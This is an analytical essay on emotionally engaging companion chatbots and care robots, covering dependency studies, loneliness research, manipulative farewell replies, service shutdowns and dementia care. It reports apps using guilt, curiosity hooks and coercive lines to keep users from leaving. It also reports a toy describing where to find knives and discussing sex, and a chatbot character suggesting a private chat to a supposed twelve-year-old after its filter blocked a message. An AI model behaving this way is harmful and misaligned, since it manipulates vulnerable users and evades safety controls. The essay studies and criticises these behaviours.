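Psychologists distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the urge to continue or return. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other, as when a gambler keeps going back to a machine he no longer enjoys.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by people's ratings after each session and wanting by their sadness each Friday. They estimated a trend in each for every participant, then sorted people by whether the trends rose or fell:

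| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting fell** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% of people who wanted the AI more while liking it less are a worrying group, and warm versions made that group larger. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. That difference and their reported odds ratio of 1.28 imply that roughly 25% of people with a warm version showed the pattern, against 21% with a cold one. Comparing emotional conversations with a warm version to policy discussions with a cold one gives one extra person in every 11.

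Kirk and colleagues describe the pattern as a signal of dependency forming, but these measures offer limited support for that conclusion. The group includes anyone whose liking fell and whose sadness rose, even slightly, and sadness tended to rise because the study was ending. The warm versions also started with higher ratings, so they had further to fall. Researchers could look for dependence directly by asking whether people had tried and failed to cut down, lost sleep, or given up time with friends. The pattern still deserves a better test, because a difference of one person in 23 would mean about 43,000 people among a million users.

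### Older adults and an emotional robot

Kirk's participants typed to a chatbot, but the care robot's owner has a machine with a face in her kitchen. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) studied a case closer to hers. They measured both emotional deception and attachment in 14 people aged 61 to 90 from two retirement villages. Twice a week for four weeks, a Pepper robot spent five to eight minutes telling each participant about the wonders of the world. With ten of them, it showed emotion in half the sessions. It raised its chin, spoke faster and at a higher pitch, and made larger gestures when the topic was happy, and did the opposite when it was sad. With the other four, it stayed neutral throughout.

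The researchers looked for deception indirectly. They reasoned that if the robot's emotions misled people, they might see it as more of a social being and agree with statements such as "Sometimes the robot seems to have real feelings". The ten participants who had seen the robot show emotion rated it as more of a social being than the four who hadn't. But those ten didn't rate it higher after its emotional sessions than after its neutral ones.

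The difference could also easily be due to chance, because the researchers compared the groups on 13 such scores and only this one differed. If the robot's emotions had no effect and the scores were independent, the probability of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95^13, or about 49%. A person can also agree that a robot "seems" to have feelings without believing that it has any.

To measure attachment, the researchers adapted a questionnaire about consumer products, with statements such as "I have a bond with Pepper". Most people scored low or medium, and the scores didn't rise over time. Two people scored high from the first measurement onwards, and both had seen the emotional robot. In interviews, four people said they would miss Pepper, including two with low attachment scores. Either the questionnaire didn't fully measure their attachment, or they would miss the visits more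 than the robot.

After the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception, both of the highly attached participants and one with medium attachment said that Pepper had deceived them. All three found the deception acceptable because the robot would otherwise have seemed too much like a machine. Highly attached participants also trusted the robot more than those with low attachment did. If this pattern held in a larger group, the people whom a false belief could harm most would be the most likely to hold it and the least likely to complain.

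A study of fourteen people can't establish that, or show whether attachment leads to the belief or the reverse. Thirteen of the participants had a partner and said they weren't lonely, so they also differ from a woman who lives alone. Van Maris and colleagues (2021) concluded that researchers lack adequate tools for judging the ethical effects of such robots, and asked whether the field should concentrate on developing those tools before more robots.

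### Whether companions make people less lonely

Besides the experiments in which companion chatbots briefly relieved loneliness, De Freitas cites a six-week study in which college students with a wellness chatbot became less lonely than students without one. This comparison shows that the chatbot was better than nothing, but a diary or any other friendly app might also have helped.

Longer-term studies are less encouraging. Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year (*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, 2026). Loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, and using chatbots for company may then have made them lonelier (Hedrih, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2026).

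In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had kept up heavy social use tended to have lower wellbeing, and this seemed to be mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. The links were weak, however, and the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside wellbeing, so unhappiness may have led people to spend less time with others and more with a chatbot.

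Zhao and colleagues avoided that problem by randomly assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users to lose access to AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became 0.10 SD less lonely and saw more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after the ban. Yet participants had hardly been using ChatGPT for company. 84% used it most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. During the ban, some participants asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas.

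The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in. Dropout was also uneven, at 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for dropout, but an adjustment can't correct for differences that nobody measured. Their result still suggests a risk for the care robot that is unrelated to affection. If a woman's daughter used to ring at eight to remind her to take her tablets, an honest, unsentimental reminder from the robot could end those calls.

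A user can also be satisfied with a companion and remain lonely. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as an object to those who felt intimately bonded to it. Group membership accounted for 34% of the variation in how far the AI satisfied people's need for closeness, but only 4% in their loneliness. The most bonded group was the least lonely, though a single survey can't show why. Even that group rated the AI's capacity to feel only 3.9 out of 7 on average.

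| Evidence | Comparison | Time | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments that De Freitas reports | A stranger, YouTube and other activities | Minutes to a week | Relief after each conversation, which didn't build up |
| The student study that De Freitas cites | No chatbot | Six weeks | Less loneliness |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm AI against cold AI | Four weeks | No detectable difference in social health, which included loneliness |
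| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI against one day | Two weeks, then two more | Less loneliness without AI |
| Folk and Dunn | Heavier and lighter use, not randomised | A year | Use may increase loneliness |
| Zhang and colleagues | Heavier and lighter use, not randomised | A year | Sustained use went with lower wellbeing |

These results are compatible. Talking to a chatbot may comfort a lonely person for an evening, but someone who does it every night instead of seeing other people may be lonelier after a few months. Chatbots also seem more helpful when compared with spending the evening alone than with seeing a friend. On present evidence, a company can reasonably say that its chatbot may relieve loneliness for a while, but not that it will make people less lonely in the long run.

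### A minimum set of measures

The care-robot team can't use every instrument, and the woman shouldn't have to fill in forms every evening. The measures below could be enough, provided the team also collects them in the households that have only a plain screen.

| What to measure | How | When | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appeal | She rates how much she enjoys talking to it, and the team compares this with the usage log | First day, one month, three months | She uses it as much as ever but enjoys it less |
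| Attachment | How sad would she be if it went away for repair? Would an identical one do? Whom did she turn to when she was last upset? | One, three and six months | The robot is the only one she turns to |
| Accurate belief | Questions with known answers, such as what it does while she is out and who can see what she tells it | After setting it up, then at one and six months | She makes more mistakes as time goes on |
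| Welfare | How often she lacks company, feels left out or feels isolated; last week's visits and calls; tablets taken correctly | Before it arrives, then at three and six months | Visits or calls drop, even if she seems content |

A small trial will miss small effects on loneliness. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people in each. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations, about what Zhao and colleagues found, would require around 1,600 households per group. With 15 per group, the team could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about one standard deviation or more. If it finds no change in loneliness, it can't conclude that the robot is harmless, so it should also ask about events that would be worrying even if they happened only once, such as the woman cancelling a holiday to avoid leaving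 the robot alone.

The team should decide in advance which results would make it remove a feature. Suppose it gives half of the robots a warmer greeting, which raises enjoyment scores by a few points in the first week. If by the third month the families of the women with those robots are phoning less often than the other families, the team should drop the greeting, even if the women still like it.

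## Letting people leave, and ending the service

Companion apps make money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, which tend to grow when people stay longer, so their makers have a reason to make it harder for users to leave. Sometimes a user wants to stay, but the company closes the service or changes the companion so much that she doesn't recognise it.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

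Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before leaving, even though they could just close the window. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three collections of chatbot conversations for phrases such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". They found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, which dates from 2008, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. People said goodbye more often after exchanging more messages, and did so in over half of the longest conversations, so the users who announce that they are leaving tend to be the ones a company would most like to keep.

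The researchers then audited six apps. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot, and then sent a farewell such as "It's time for me to head out". They collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

- **Premature exit** (34% of the manipulative replies) makes the user feel that she is leaving too soon.
- **Emotional neglect** (21%) implies that her leaving hurts the chatbot.
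- **Emotional pressure to respond** (20%) pushes her to answer a question.
- **Fear of missing out** (16%) hints at something that she will get if she stays.
- **Physical or coercive restraint** (13%) describes her as unable to leave without the chatbot's permission.
- **Ignoring the farewell** (3%) means carrying on as though she hadn't said it.

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. Across the five popular companion apps, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative. Of 200 replies each, PolyBuzz had 118 manipulative ones, Talkie 114, Replika 62, Character.AI 53 and Chai 27. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, had none, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. An early abstract of the paper gave the overall share as 43%, but the later version gives 37.4%.

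That figure counts each app equally, however many people use it, so it isn't the chance that a typical user will get one of these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers also picked popular characters at random. Users write many of the characters on such platforms, and someone who writes a jealous character presumably wants it to object when they leave. This may explain some of the replies in which the chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm. It doesn't explain Replika's replies well, because Replika offers a single companion and markets it as caring.

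De Freitas and colleagues leave open how the behaviour arises. A company might have written it into the chatbot's instructions or trained the model on whatever kept people talking, or the model might be imitating clingy characters in fiction. The origin matters to a designer mainly because it determines how to fix the behaviour. Anyone can run the same audit on their own product in a few days, and a company that finds the behaviour and changes nothing is choosing to keep it.

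### What kept people talking

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Participants then saw a pop-up saying that their required time was over, and had to choose one of three farewells to send. Jessie gave one of six replies, assigned at random. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

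The table shows what they did next. Its last column comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read a similar exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds spent after it | Messages sent after it | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
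| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's claim that they increased engagement by up to 14 times refers to the number of messages. That figure is so large partly because hardly anyone sent a message after the neutral farewell. The 82 extra seconds that people spent after the curiosity hook give a better idea of its effect.

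With the hook, the chatbot says it has something to tell the user but withholds it, so she has to reply to find out. In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, the hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment was about 57 with or without it. This suggests that people stayed because they were curious, not because they were having a good time. The hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on much of a bond with the chatbot.

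Anger had a different effect. People who were annoyed by the replies sent more messages and wrote more words, telling Jessie off before they left, but their anger didn't account for any extra time. One participant asked, "Are you threatening me?" Guilt made no detectable difference. The researchers had half expected this, because people rarely feel guilty about leaving someone they met 15 minutes earlier.

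Curiosity and anger probably don't fully explain why people stayed. In the follow-up, reported curiosity accounted for an average of only six or seven extra seconds, far less than the hook had added in the first experiment. Politeness may explain much of the rest. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued. Participants were polite to Jessie in 43% of them and repeated that they were leaving in 75%. One participant kept reassuring the chatbot after it had asked, "Don't I matter to you at all?"

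The experiment also didn't test an ordinary friendly question, such as "Bye! Same time tomorrow?" The neutral reply closed the conversation, whereas the other five invited an answer. A friendly question might also have kept people for another half a minute, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from manipulation and how much from the habit of answering when somebody speaks. Even so, a company that exploits this habit is delaying someone who has said she wants to go.

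The figures on whether people wanted to quit should worry regulators more than the figures on how long they stayed. Readers disliked the needy and coercive replies, and after the first experiment some participants complained on Reddit that the chatbot was clingy or possessive. But the curiosity hook, which kept people longest, made readers no more inclined to quit than a neutral farewell did. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation. But in his own data, readers rated all five replies, including the hook, as more manipulative than the neutral one, so they seem to have noticed the trick and not minded it much. Either way, a company that removes only what customers complain about will keep the most effective tactic.

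### From a paid study to an ordinary evening

Jessie's users said goodbye because a timer had run out, and they had nowhere to be. Somebody whose bus has just arrived will ignore "one more thing", but somebody who is alone at midnight may not. The participants may also have wondered whether the researchers wanted them to stay. Because they were randomly assigned, this can't explain the differences between the replies' effects unless some replies looked more like part of the task than others.

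The participants had also only just met the companion. Guilt might work much better on a user who has talked to the same companion for a year, and finding no guilt among strangers doesn't rule that out. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, many people gave up unpaid time to say goodbye to a chatbot after a month, which suggests that some sense of obligation develops.

Repetition could weaken or strengthen the effect. After a month, a user may have learned that the companion's "one more thing" is never worth hearing, or she may have stopped trying to leave when she planned to. If the first-day effect lasted and she met the hook every night, she would lose only about eight hours a year (82 seconds times 365). A companion that repeatedly tells a lonely person that leaving is unkind might do more harm, and measuring the extra time wouldn't detect that harm.

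The experiments show only that one sentence can change what people do in the minutes after a goodbye. A company could learn more by randomising the farewells in its own app for three months and asking users about their sleep, their evenings and whether they had wanted to stay. It would need users' consent and should leave out replies that imply suffering or restraint.

### Goodbyes as dark patterns

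A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users towards the company's interest and against their own. Some older dark patterns also appear when people try to leave a service or refuse an offer. De Freitas and colleagues mention buttons that shame people for declining ("No, I like paying full price") and services that let customers delete an account only from a desktop computer.

Michal Luria and colleagues have written a taxonomy of such designs in chatbots. Karpas names three of the kinds it covers: data extraction, coercive monetisation, and using emotional manipulation or a sense of intimacy to prolong engagement. Most of the farewell tactics belong to the emotional kind, but they can overlap with the others. Pressing a user to answer a personal question before she leaves also extracts data. De Freitas and colleagues quote a hook that offers the user a selfie, and if the app charged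 for the picture, the hook would also be a sales pitch.

Delaying somebody isn't always a dark pattern. Suppose the care robot's owner says goodnight at ten to eight, and her last tablet is due at eight. The robot ought to stop her, and saying "Your white tablet is due in ten minutes" tells her why immediately. "Before you go, there's something you should know" might get her attention more reliably, but she would have to stay to find out whether it was important.

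### A goodbye that lets her go

Suppose a team finds that its companion chatbot answers farewells with Jessie's neediest line, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Replacing it with "Session ended" would be honest but rather bleak. A writer might first try something warmer, such as "I'll be sad, but go and enjoy your evening." That gives the user permission to leave, but she now thinks that her evening out has made somebody unhappy.

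She may have liked the original because it made her feel that she mattered. The chatbot can acknowledge her without claiming to need her by mentioning something she has told it, as in "Goodnight, and good luck to your sister on Tuesday." Here the chatbot claims no feelings and asks nothing, so she can close the app without leaving a question unanswered. The team should not add "I'll always be here", because that will be true only as long as the company can afford to run the service.

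If a user replies after saying goodbye, the chatbot shouldn't assume they have changed their mind about leaving. In three-quarters of the conversations with Jessie that continued after a goodbye, the person said again that they were leaving. If the user writes "thanks, night", the best answer is a very short one or none.

A chatbot should interrupt a goodbye if the user has spent the evening talking about dying. It should ask directly whether she is safe, say openly why it is asking, and tell her how to reach someone. Designers need to test this case separately, because a rule against ever delaying a user who wants to leave would be badly wrong here.

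### Companions that change or disappear

Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023 after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. Fabes (2026) recounts in *Me and My Bot* that users described losing a partner, and one wrote of crying after a last loving conversation. In this account, the moderators of a Reddit forum, rather than the company, posted advice on suicide prevention. The chief executive later acknowledged that the companions' personalities had gone and, with them, each user's "unique relationship".

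A companion that changes is in some ways harder to mourn than one that disappears, because the name, the face and the old messages are still there, and every time the user opens the app she finds it acting like a stranger. Companies often cause such changes unintentionally when they switch to a new language model, which behaves differently even with the same instructions.

Fabes provides some evidence that this is a common worry. The study used three language models to classify 5,504 Reddit posts from communities devoted to companion chatbots, 2,500 of which concerned the writer's own companion. About 21% of those 2,500 were mainly about continuity, which includes changes in personality, lost memories, and comparing or moving between services. Only posts about the relationship itself were more common, at 39%. Some of the continuity posts may only offer advice about switching apps, so the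 figure doesn't mean that a fifth of these users were grieving. But the search terms included "soulmate" and "attached", which should have favoured posts about love over posts about software updates.

OpenAI met a similar reaction in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. Users who had grown attached to the older model protested that they had lost a friend. The company restored it for paying customers within days, and finally withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI had already had to undo an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, so it had a reasonable case for moving people to another model, but a weaker one for doing so without warning the first time.

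Ending a robot's service adds the problem that its body remains in the house. Moxie was a small robot for children aged about five to ten, and its conversation depended on the maker's servers. In December 2024 the company, Embodied, announced that it was closing because a funding round had collapsed. It couldn't tell families exactly when the robot would stop talking, only that it might be within days, and it sent parents a letter to help them explain this to their children. It later released software that let owners run Moxie from their own computers, which was a decent thing to do, but few parents have the technical skill to set this up.

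The original Aibo stayed usable for much longer after it was discontinued. Sony stopped making the robot dog in 2006 and stopped repairing it in 2014, but its software ran inside the dog, so an Aibo in good condition kept working. Former Sony engineers repaired broken ones with parts from donated dogs. At a temple in Isumi, east of Tokyo, priests held funerals for the donated dogs before the engineers took them apart. The dogs still failed, but usually one at a time, from worn joints and dead batteries, and owners could call someone who would try to help.

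This grief doesn't mean that a company was wrong to end or change a product. Replika was responding to a regulator, and Embodied had run out of money. But some of the grief was avoidable. Several of these endings were worse because users didn't expect them, and Moxie was designed in a way that made children's robots suddenly go silent when the company went bankrupt.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

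Character.AI's bankruptcy is the largest test so far, and it is still under way. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports. Families had sued it, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots.

In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that the service and their subscriptions would continue for the time being, but that it would wind the platform down if nobody made a suitable offer. It reminded them that they could export their data or delete their accounts, and said it intended to warn subscribers before any change to paid features. This was much better than what Moxie's owners got, although the company didn't guarantee the warning, and a bankrupt company can't promise much more.

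On 3 December, Dent (2026) reported in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* a sale to a little-known company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer bid over $32 million for the consumer platform and plans to keep it running, while Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain other assets. The company expects to complete both deals around the end of the year, but a court still has to approve them, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December. In early December the service was still running, and users didn't yet know for certain who would own it in January.

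Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the proposed sale of Character.AI chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts. People had told the characters about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The records are linked to users' profiles, internet addresses, and the risk scores Character.AI gave to people it had flagged. The states said the proposed terms wouldn't require the buyer to honour requests to delete any of this data.

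Character.AI has since said that the accounts and data of users under 18 won't go to the buyer. It denies that this is a sale to a data broker, and says it is transferring adults' information so that they can keep their characters and chat histories. That is a fair point, since the Replika episode shows that losing a companion can hurt users. But the transfer also gives users' private conversations to a company they didn't choose, and the auction announcement promises high privacy standards without mentioning deletion requests.

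A company can avoid most of this conflict by asking each user whether they want to move to the new owner, take a copy and delete the rest, or delete everything. It is harder to decide what to do about users who never answer. It seems better not to transfer their chats, because anyone strongly attached to a character will probably log in and see the question, while those who don't answer are more likely to have forgotten the records exist.

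### What to settle before the first sale

A failing company has few staff, creditors who want its assets, and a strong incentive to sound hopeful. The care-robot team should therefore decide in advance, while there is still money, how the service will end, and write the decision into the contract.

**Notice.** With a fortnight's notice, the widower who switches on his robot once a week could use it only twice more. Three months would let him use it about thirteen times, and give his family time to find another way to remind him about his pills. The company should also write to a relative, if he agrees, because an announcement inside an app reaches only people who open it. Companies will object that warning customers of a possible collapse can bring it about, but they can avoid the need for an early warning by funding the notice period in advance. If the talking service costs $4 a month for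 each robot, the company can add $12 to the price and place it with an independent trustee. It can then wait until it has failed to give notice, and the service will still run for three months.

**Personality changes.** The company should first give a new language model to a few long-time owners who volunteer, since new owners can't tell that anything has changed. It can't honestly promise that the robot's character will never change, but it should explain plainly what will change and when, and let other owners delay the update for a while unless safety or the law requires it immediately.

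An export of old conversations gives a user a record of her companion, but she needs more to recreate it on another service. She would need at least the list of things it remembers about her, its settings and its description, in a form that the other service can read. Even then, a different model will sound different, and the company should tell her so before she tries. The woman with the care robot mostly needs a paper copy of her medication schedule.

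**Continued basic function.** Aibo kept working after Sony ended support because it didn't need Sony's computers. The care robot's clock, tablet list and spoken reminders should run inside the robot, so that its owner still gets her reminders if the servers shut down, even if she can no longer have conversations with it. The most dangerous failure would be if the reminders stopped without warning and she assumed that no tablet was due. If the robot can't do its job, it should display a warning in large letters with her pharmacist's number. The team could also arrange for somebody outside the company to hold the software and the keys needed to install it, and to release them if the company closes.

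**Honesty about how long the service may last.** If a young company has a one-in-ten chance of closing in any given year, its chance of surviving five years is 0.9^5, or about 59%. A healthy woman of 75 could easily outlive the service, so "a friend for life" on the box would mislead her even if everything the robot said about its feelings were true. The box could instead say, "We guarantee the talking service until December 2029. After that it may end, with three months' notice. Tablet reminders work without it." Some customers will decide not to buy the robot after reading this, perhaps including a few who would have been very unhappy if the service had ended in 2030.

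When the service is ending, a person should tell the user first, and the robot shouldn't act out a death or ask the user to save it by renewing. It could say, "From the first of April I won't be able to hold a conversation. I'll still tell you when your tablets are due." If the user wants to say goodbye to the robot, the team should keep the servers running long enough for that.

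## Designing for children and for people with dementia

Most safeguards for emotionally engaging robots and chatbots depend on the user doing something, such as reading the claims on the box, remembering the installer's demonstration, or turning off a greeting she has started to believe. A four-year-old can't do any of that, and a woman with dementia may do it one day and forget it the next. Yet these users may also gain the most from a machine that responds to them. A care home resident who can no longer follow a conversation can still stroke a robot's warm fur, and a child too shy to read aloud in class may read to a robot.

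The care robot could serve a child and a person with dementia in the same flat. Its owner might begin to lose her memory, and her seven-year-old grandson might stay with her at weekends. She may forget each morning that the robot is a machine, and he may tell his teacher that it is his best friend.

### What the Paro trials found

Wendy Moyle and colleagues published the largest trial of Paro, the robot seal, in 2017. They randomly assigned 28 care homes in Queensland, with 415 residents who had dementia, to one of three conditions. In some homes, residents spent 15 minutes with Paro three times a week for ten weeks, without staff leading the sessions. In others, residents had the same seal with its robotic features switched off, which made it a heavy plush toy. The remaining homes continued their usual care.

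Video recordings showed that residents talked to the working seal and looked at it more than they did with the switched-off one. Residents given the working seal also showed more pleasure and less agitation than those who had usual care, but they did no better on either measure than those given the switched-off seal. A standard agitation questionnaire found no difference between any of the groups. An economic analysis of the same trial found that the plush version was slightly better value.

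Other trials are much smaller. Nina Jøranson and colleagues tested group sessions with Paro in Norwegian nursing homes. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* compared more and less frequent use. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* describes a comparison with a stuffed lion. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* lists a New Zealand trial in which the other residents did ordinary activities.

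| Trial | People | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queensland | 415 in 28 homes | Paro switched off, or usual care | More engagement than with the switched-off seal, but no less agitation |
| Norway | 60 in ten nursing homes | Usual care | Less agitation and depression three months after the sessions ended |
| Six group homes | 85 | Paro once a week instead of three times | Three sessions reduced caregivers' burden by 3.29 points; the effect on symptoms was unclear |
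| New Zealand | 34 | Crafts, films or bingo | No main effect on quality of life, and slightly less loneliness |
| Stuffed lion | 30 | The lion | Residents talked more to Paro |

The group-home trial reports a "clinically meaningful" improvement in symptoms and blames its small size for the lack of statistical significance. That is one possibility, but the 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of 4.10 points to a worsening of 0.15, so there may have been little effect. Eighty-five residents in six homes also provide less information than 85 unrelated people, because residents of one home share staff and routines. If the correlation within homes was 0.05, a plausible figure, they were worth about 51 independent people:

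85 / (1 + (14.2 − 1) × 0.05) ≈ 51

The clearest result in that trial was for the caregivers, who also supplied the ratings and knew how often the seal was brought in. Relieving exhausted caregivers is worthwhile and probably helps residents too, but it can't by itself justify giving a resident something that misleads her.

A home choosing between a robot and a visitor needs a study that compares the two. Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023), in *PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults*, gave 45 hospital patients two one-hour sessions with Paro and gave 42 others a research assistant's company instead. They report that pain and agitation scores fell with the robot. *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, a systematic review, also found two studies in which Paro reduced the need for psychiatric medication. That would be a strong reason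 to use it, since the drugs homes give for agitation can cause falls and strokes.

### Whether the comfort needs a false belief

If residents would get the same comfort while knowing that Paro is a robot, nobody has to weigh that comfort against a deception. The Queensland trial gives some reason to think they would, since the seal's movement and sounds increased residents' interest but had no detectable calming effect beyond that of a soft, heavy toy. The trial didn't test this directly, though, because it varied the seal's movement rather than residents' beliefs, and a resident can mistake even a motionless seal for a live one, as some do with dolls.

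*Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a ten-week study in which people with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more from Paro. They are presumably the most able to remember that it's a robot. This is only weak evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on forgetting that, because they may also be more able to respond to anything.

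Some residents may calm down only when they think the robot seal is alive. The duty Sparrow describes, to see the world accurately, hardly applies to someone whose illness prevents her from fulfilling it. Correcting her may only distress her, since she could forget the explanation within minutes but stay upset. But the belief can also harm her. She may hide food for the seal, lie awake worrying about it, or refuse to leave it when her son comes to take her out. Her family may find it humiliating to see her mothering a machine, though their embarrassment should count for less than her comfort.

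Leaving a belief alone is easier to justify than creating one. If a woman with dementia is contentedly talking to a robot seal, a nurse can stay silent without taking anything from her. But if the nurse hands her the seal and says "Here's your baby," the nurse has invented a baby for her to look after, when "Would you like to hold the seal?" would probably have worked as well.

### Who may consent

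A diagnosis of dementia doesn't settle whether somebody can consent. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person has capacity to make a particular decision if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. She can still have capacity if she retains the information only for a short time. A woman with dementia might therefore be able to decide whether to hold a robotic seal this afternoon, since she can decide afresh at every session. She might not be able to decide whether to let the company behind a talking care robot store a year of her conversations, because she would have to keep the consequences in mind.

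When she can't decide, the Act requires others to act in her best interests, which includes considering her past and present wishes. These can conflict. For example, a retired engineer might have told her daughter never to let anyone give her a stuffed toy, but now beam whenever someone brings her Paro. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that wishes a person formed with full capacity should govern her later care, because they express her idea of her own life. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that this can sacrifice the interests of the person as she is now to values she no longer remembers having.

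If a person with dementia can push a toy away at any time, her present pleasure seems a better guide than her earlier wishes. Her earlier wishes should weigh more when the decision is lasting or she can't notice the harm, as with recordings of her private life. Whoever decides for her shouldn't profit from the decision. This rules out the robot company, and a care home should be careful if the robot lets it cut staff. Her refusal should count even if she can't give a reason, so a session should end if she turns her face away, even if her daughter signed a consent form.

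### When a resident asks whether the seal is alive

Staff in dementia care already have to decide how truthful to be. In 2006, Ian James and colleagues reported that nearly all of the 112 care staff they surveyed had lied to residents, usually to spare them distress. Anna Day and colleagues interviewed people with dementia and found that many accepted lies told in a person's best interests but worried about what would happen if the person noticed. In 2016, an inquiry by the Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, advised staff to start as close to the whole truth as they can and to move away from it only when it causes distress.

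A question about a robot is easier than a question about a dead husband, because the truthful answer is rarely a tragedy. Staff could agree on answers such as these:

| What she says or does | What staff might say | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Is it alive?" | "It's a robot seal. Would you like to stroke it?" | She has asked sincerely, and the answer lets her go on enjoying it |
| She asks again five minutes later | The same answer, in the same tone | To her it's a new question |
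| She chats to it and calls it a good boy | Nothing about robots | People talk like this to cars and plants, and she hasn't asked |
| "He's hungry, I must feed him" | "He never needs any food. Did you have a pet?" | It removes the worry truthfully and gives her something to talk about |
| She cries when she hears that it isn't real | "I'm sorry, that was upsetting." Then a walk, or a cup of tea | Her distress comes first, and staff can try another activity next time |

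A resident's care plan should record what staff will tell her when she asks about the robot. Otherwise one nurse may tell her it's a robot and another that it's asleep, and if she notices the difference, she will have good reason to distrust both. If the truth upsets her every time, the home should try replacing the robot with an ordinary cushion before deciding to lie to her.

### Tests of toys and companion chatbots

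AI toys combine a soft body with a language model that can say almost anything. In late 2025, the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested several of them. Kumma, a teddy bear from the company FoloToy, told testers where to find knives and matches and, in longer conversations, discussed sexual practices in detail. FoloToy withdrew the bear but soon put it back on sale after a safety review. Other toys behaved more like companion apps, and some expressed dismay when a tester said goodbye.

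In 2026, Cambridge researchers who had watched young children play with Gabbo, a talking soft toy, described the opposite fault. When a five-year-old told the toy that he loved it, it reminded him to follow its guidelines. The toy didn't falsely claim to love him, but a small child could easily hear this reply as a rejection. "Thank you! I'm a toy, and I'm for playing with" would have been honest and much kinder.

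Children also get onto services meant for older users. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a Character.AI character, supposedly aged 21, who assured a researcher posing as a twelve-year-old that "no one can see us". When the company's filter blocked one of the character's messages, the character suggested continuing in a private chat. The researcher was deliberately looking for harmful behavior, so the test can't show how often children meet such a character, but it does show why filtering individual messages isn't enough, since the secrecy was as dangerous as the sexual content.

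Nearly three-quarters of teenagers had used AI companions in 2025, according to *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet by the American children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. About a third found talking to them as satisfying as talking to friends, and a third had felt uncomfortable with something a chatbot did. These figures show that many teenagers could be affected, but they don't measure how many have been harmed.

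### When to correct a child

When a child says of a talking toy, "Bear is my friend," this can mean that Bear is fun to play with, which is true. Children with imaginary companions generally know that they made them up, and some remind adults of it. A talking toy differs because it gives its own replies and can take the game somewhere the child didn't choose. A parent can learn more by asking a practical question, such as "What does Bear do while you're at school?", than by asking whether Bear is real. The child might say that Bear waits by the window and gets sad.

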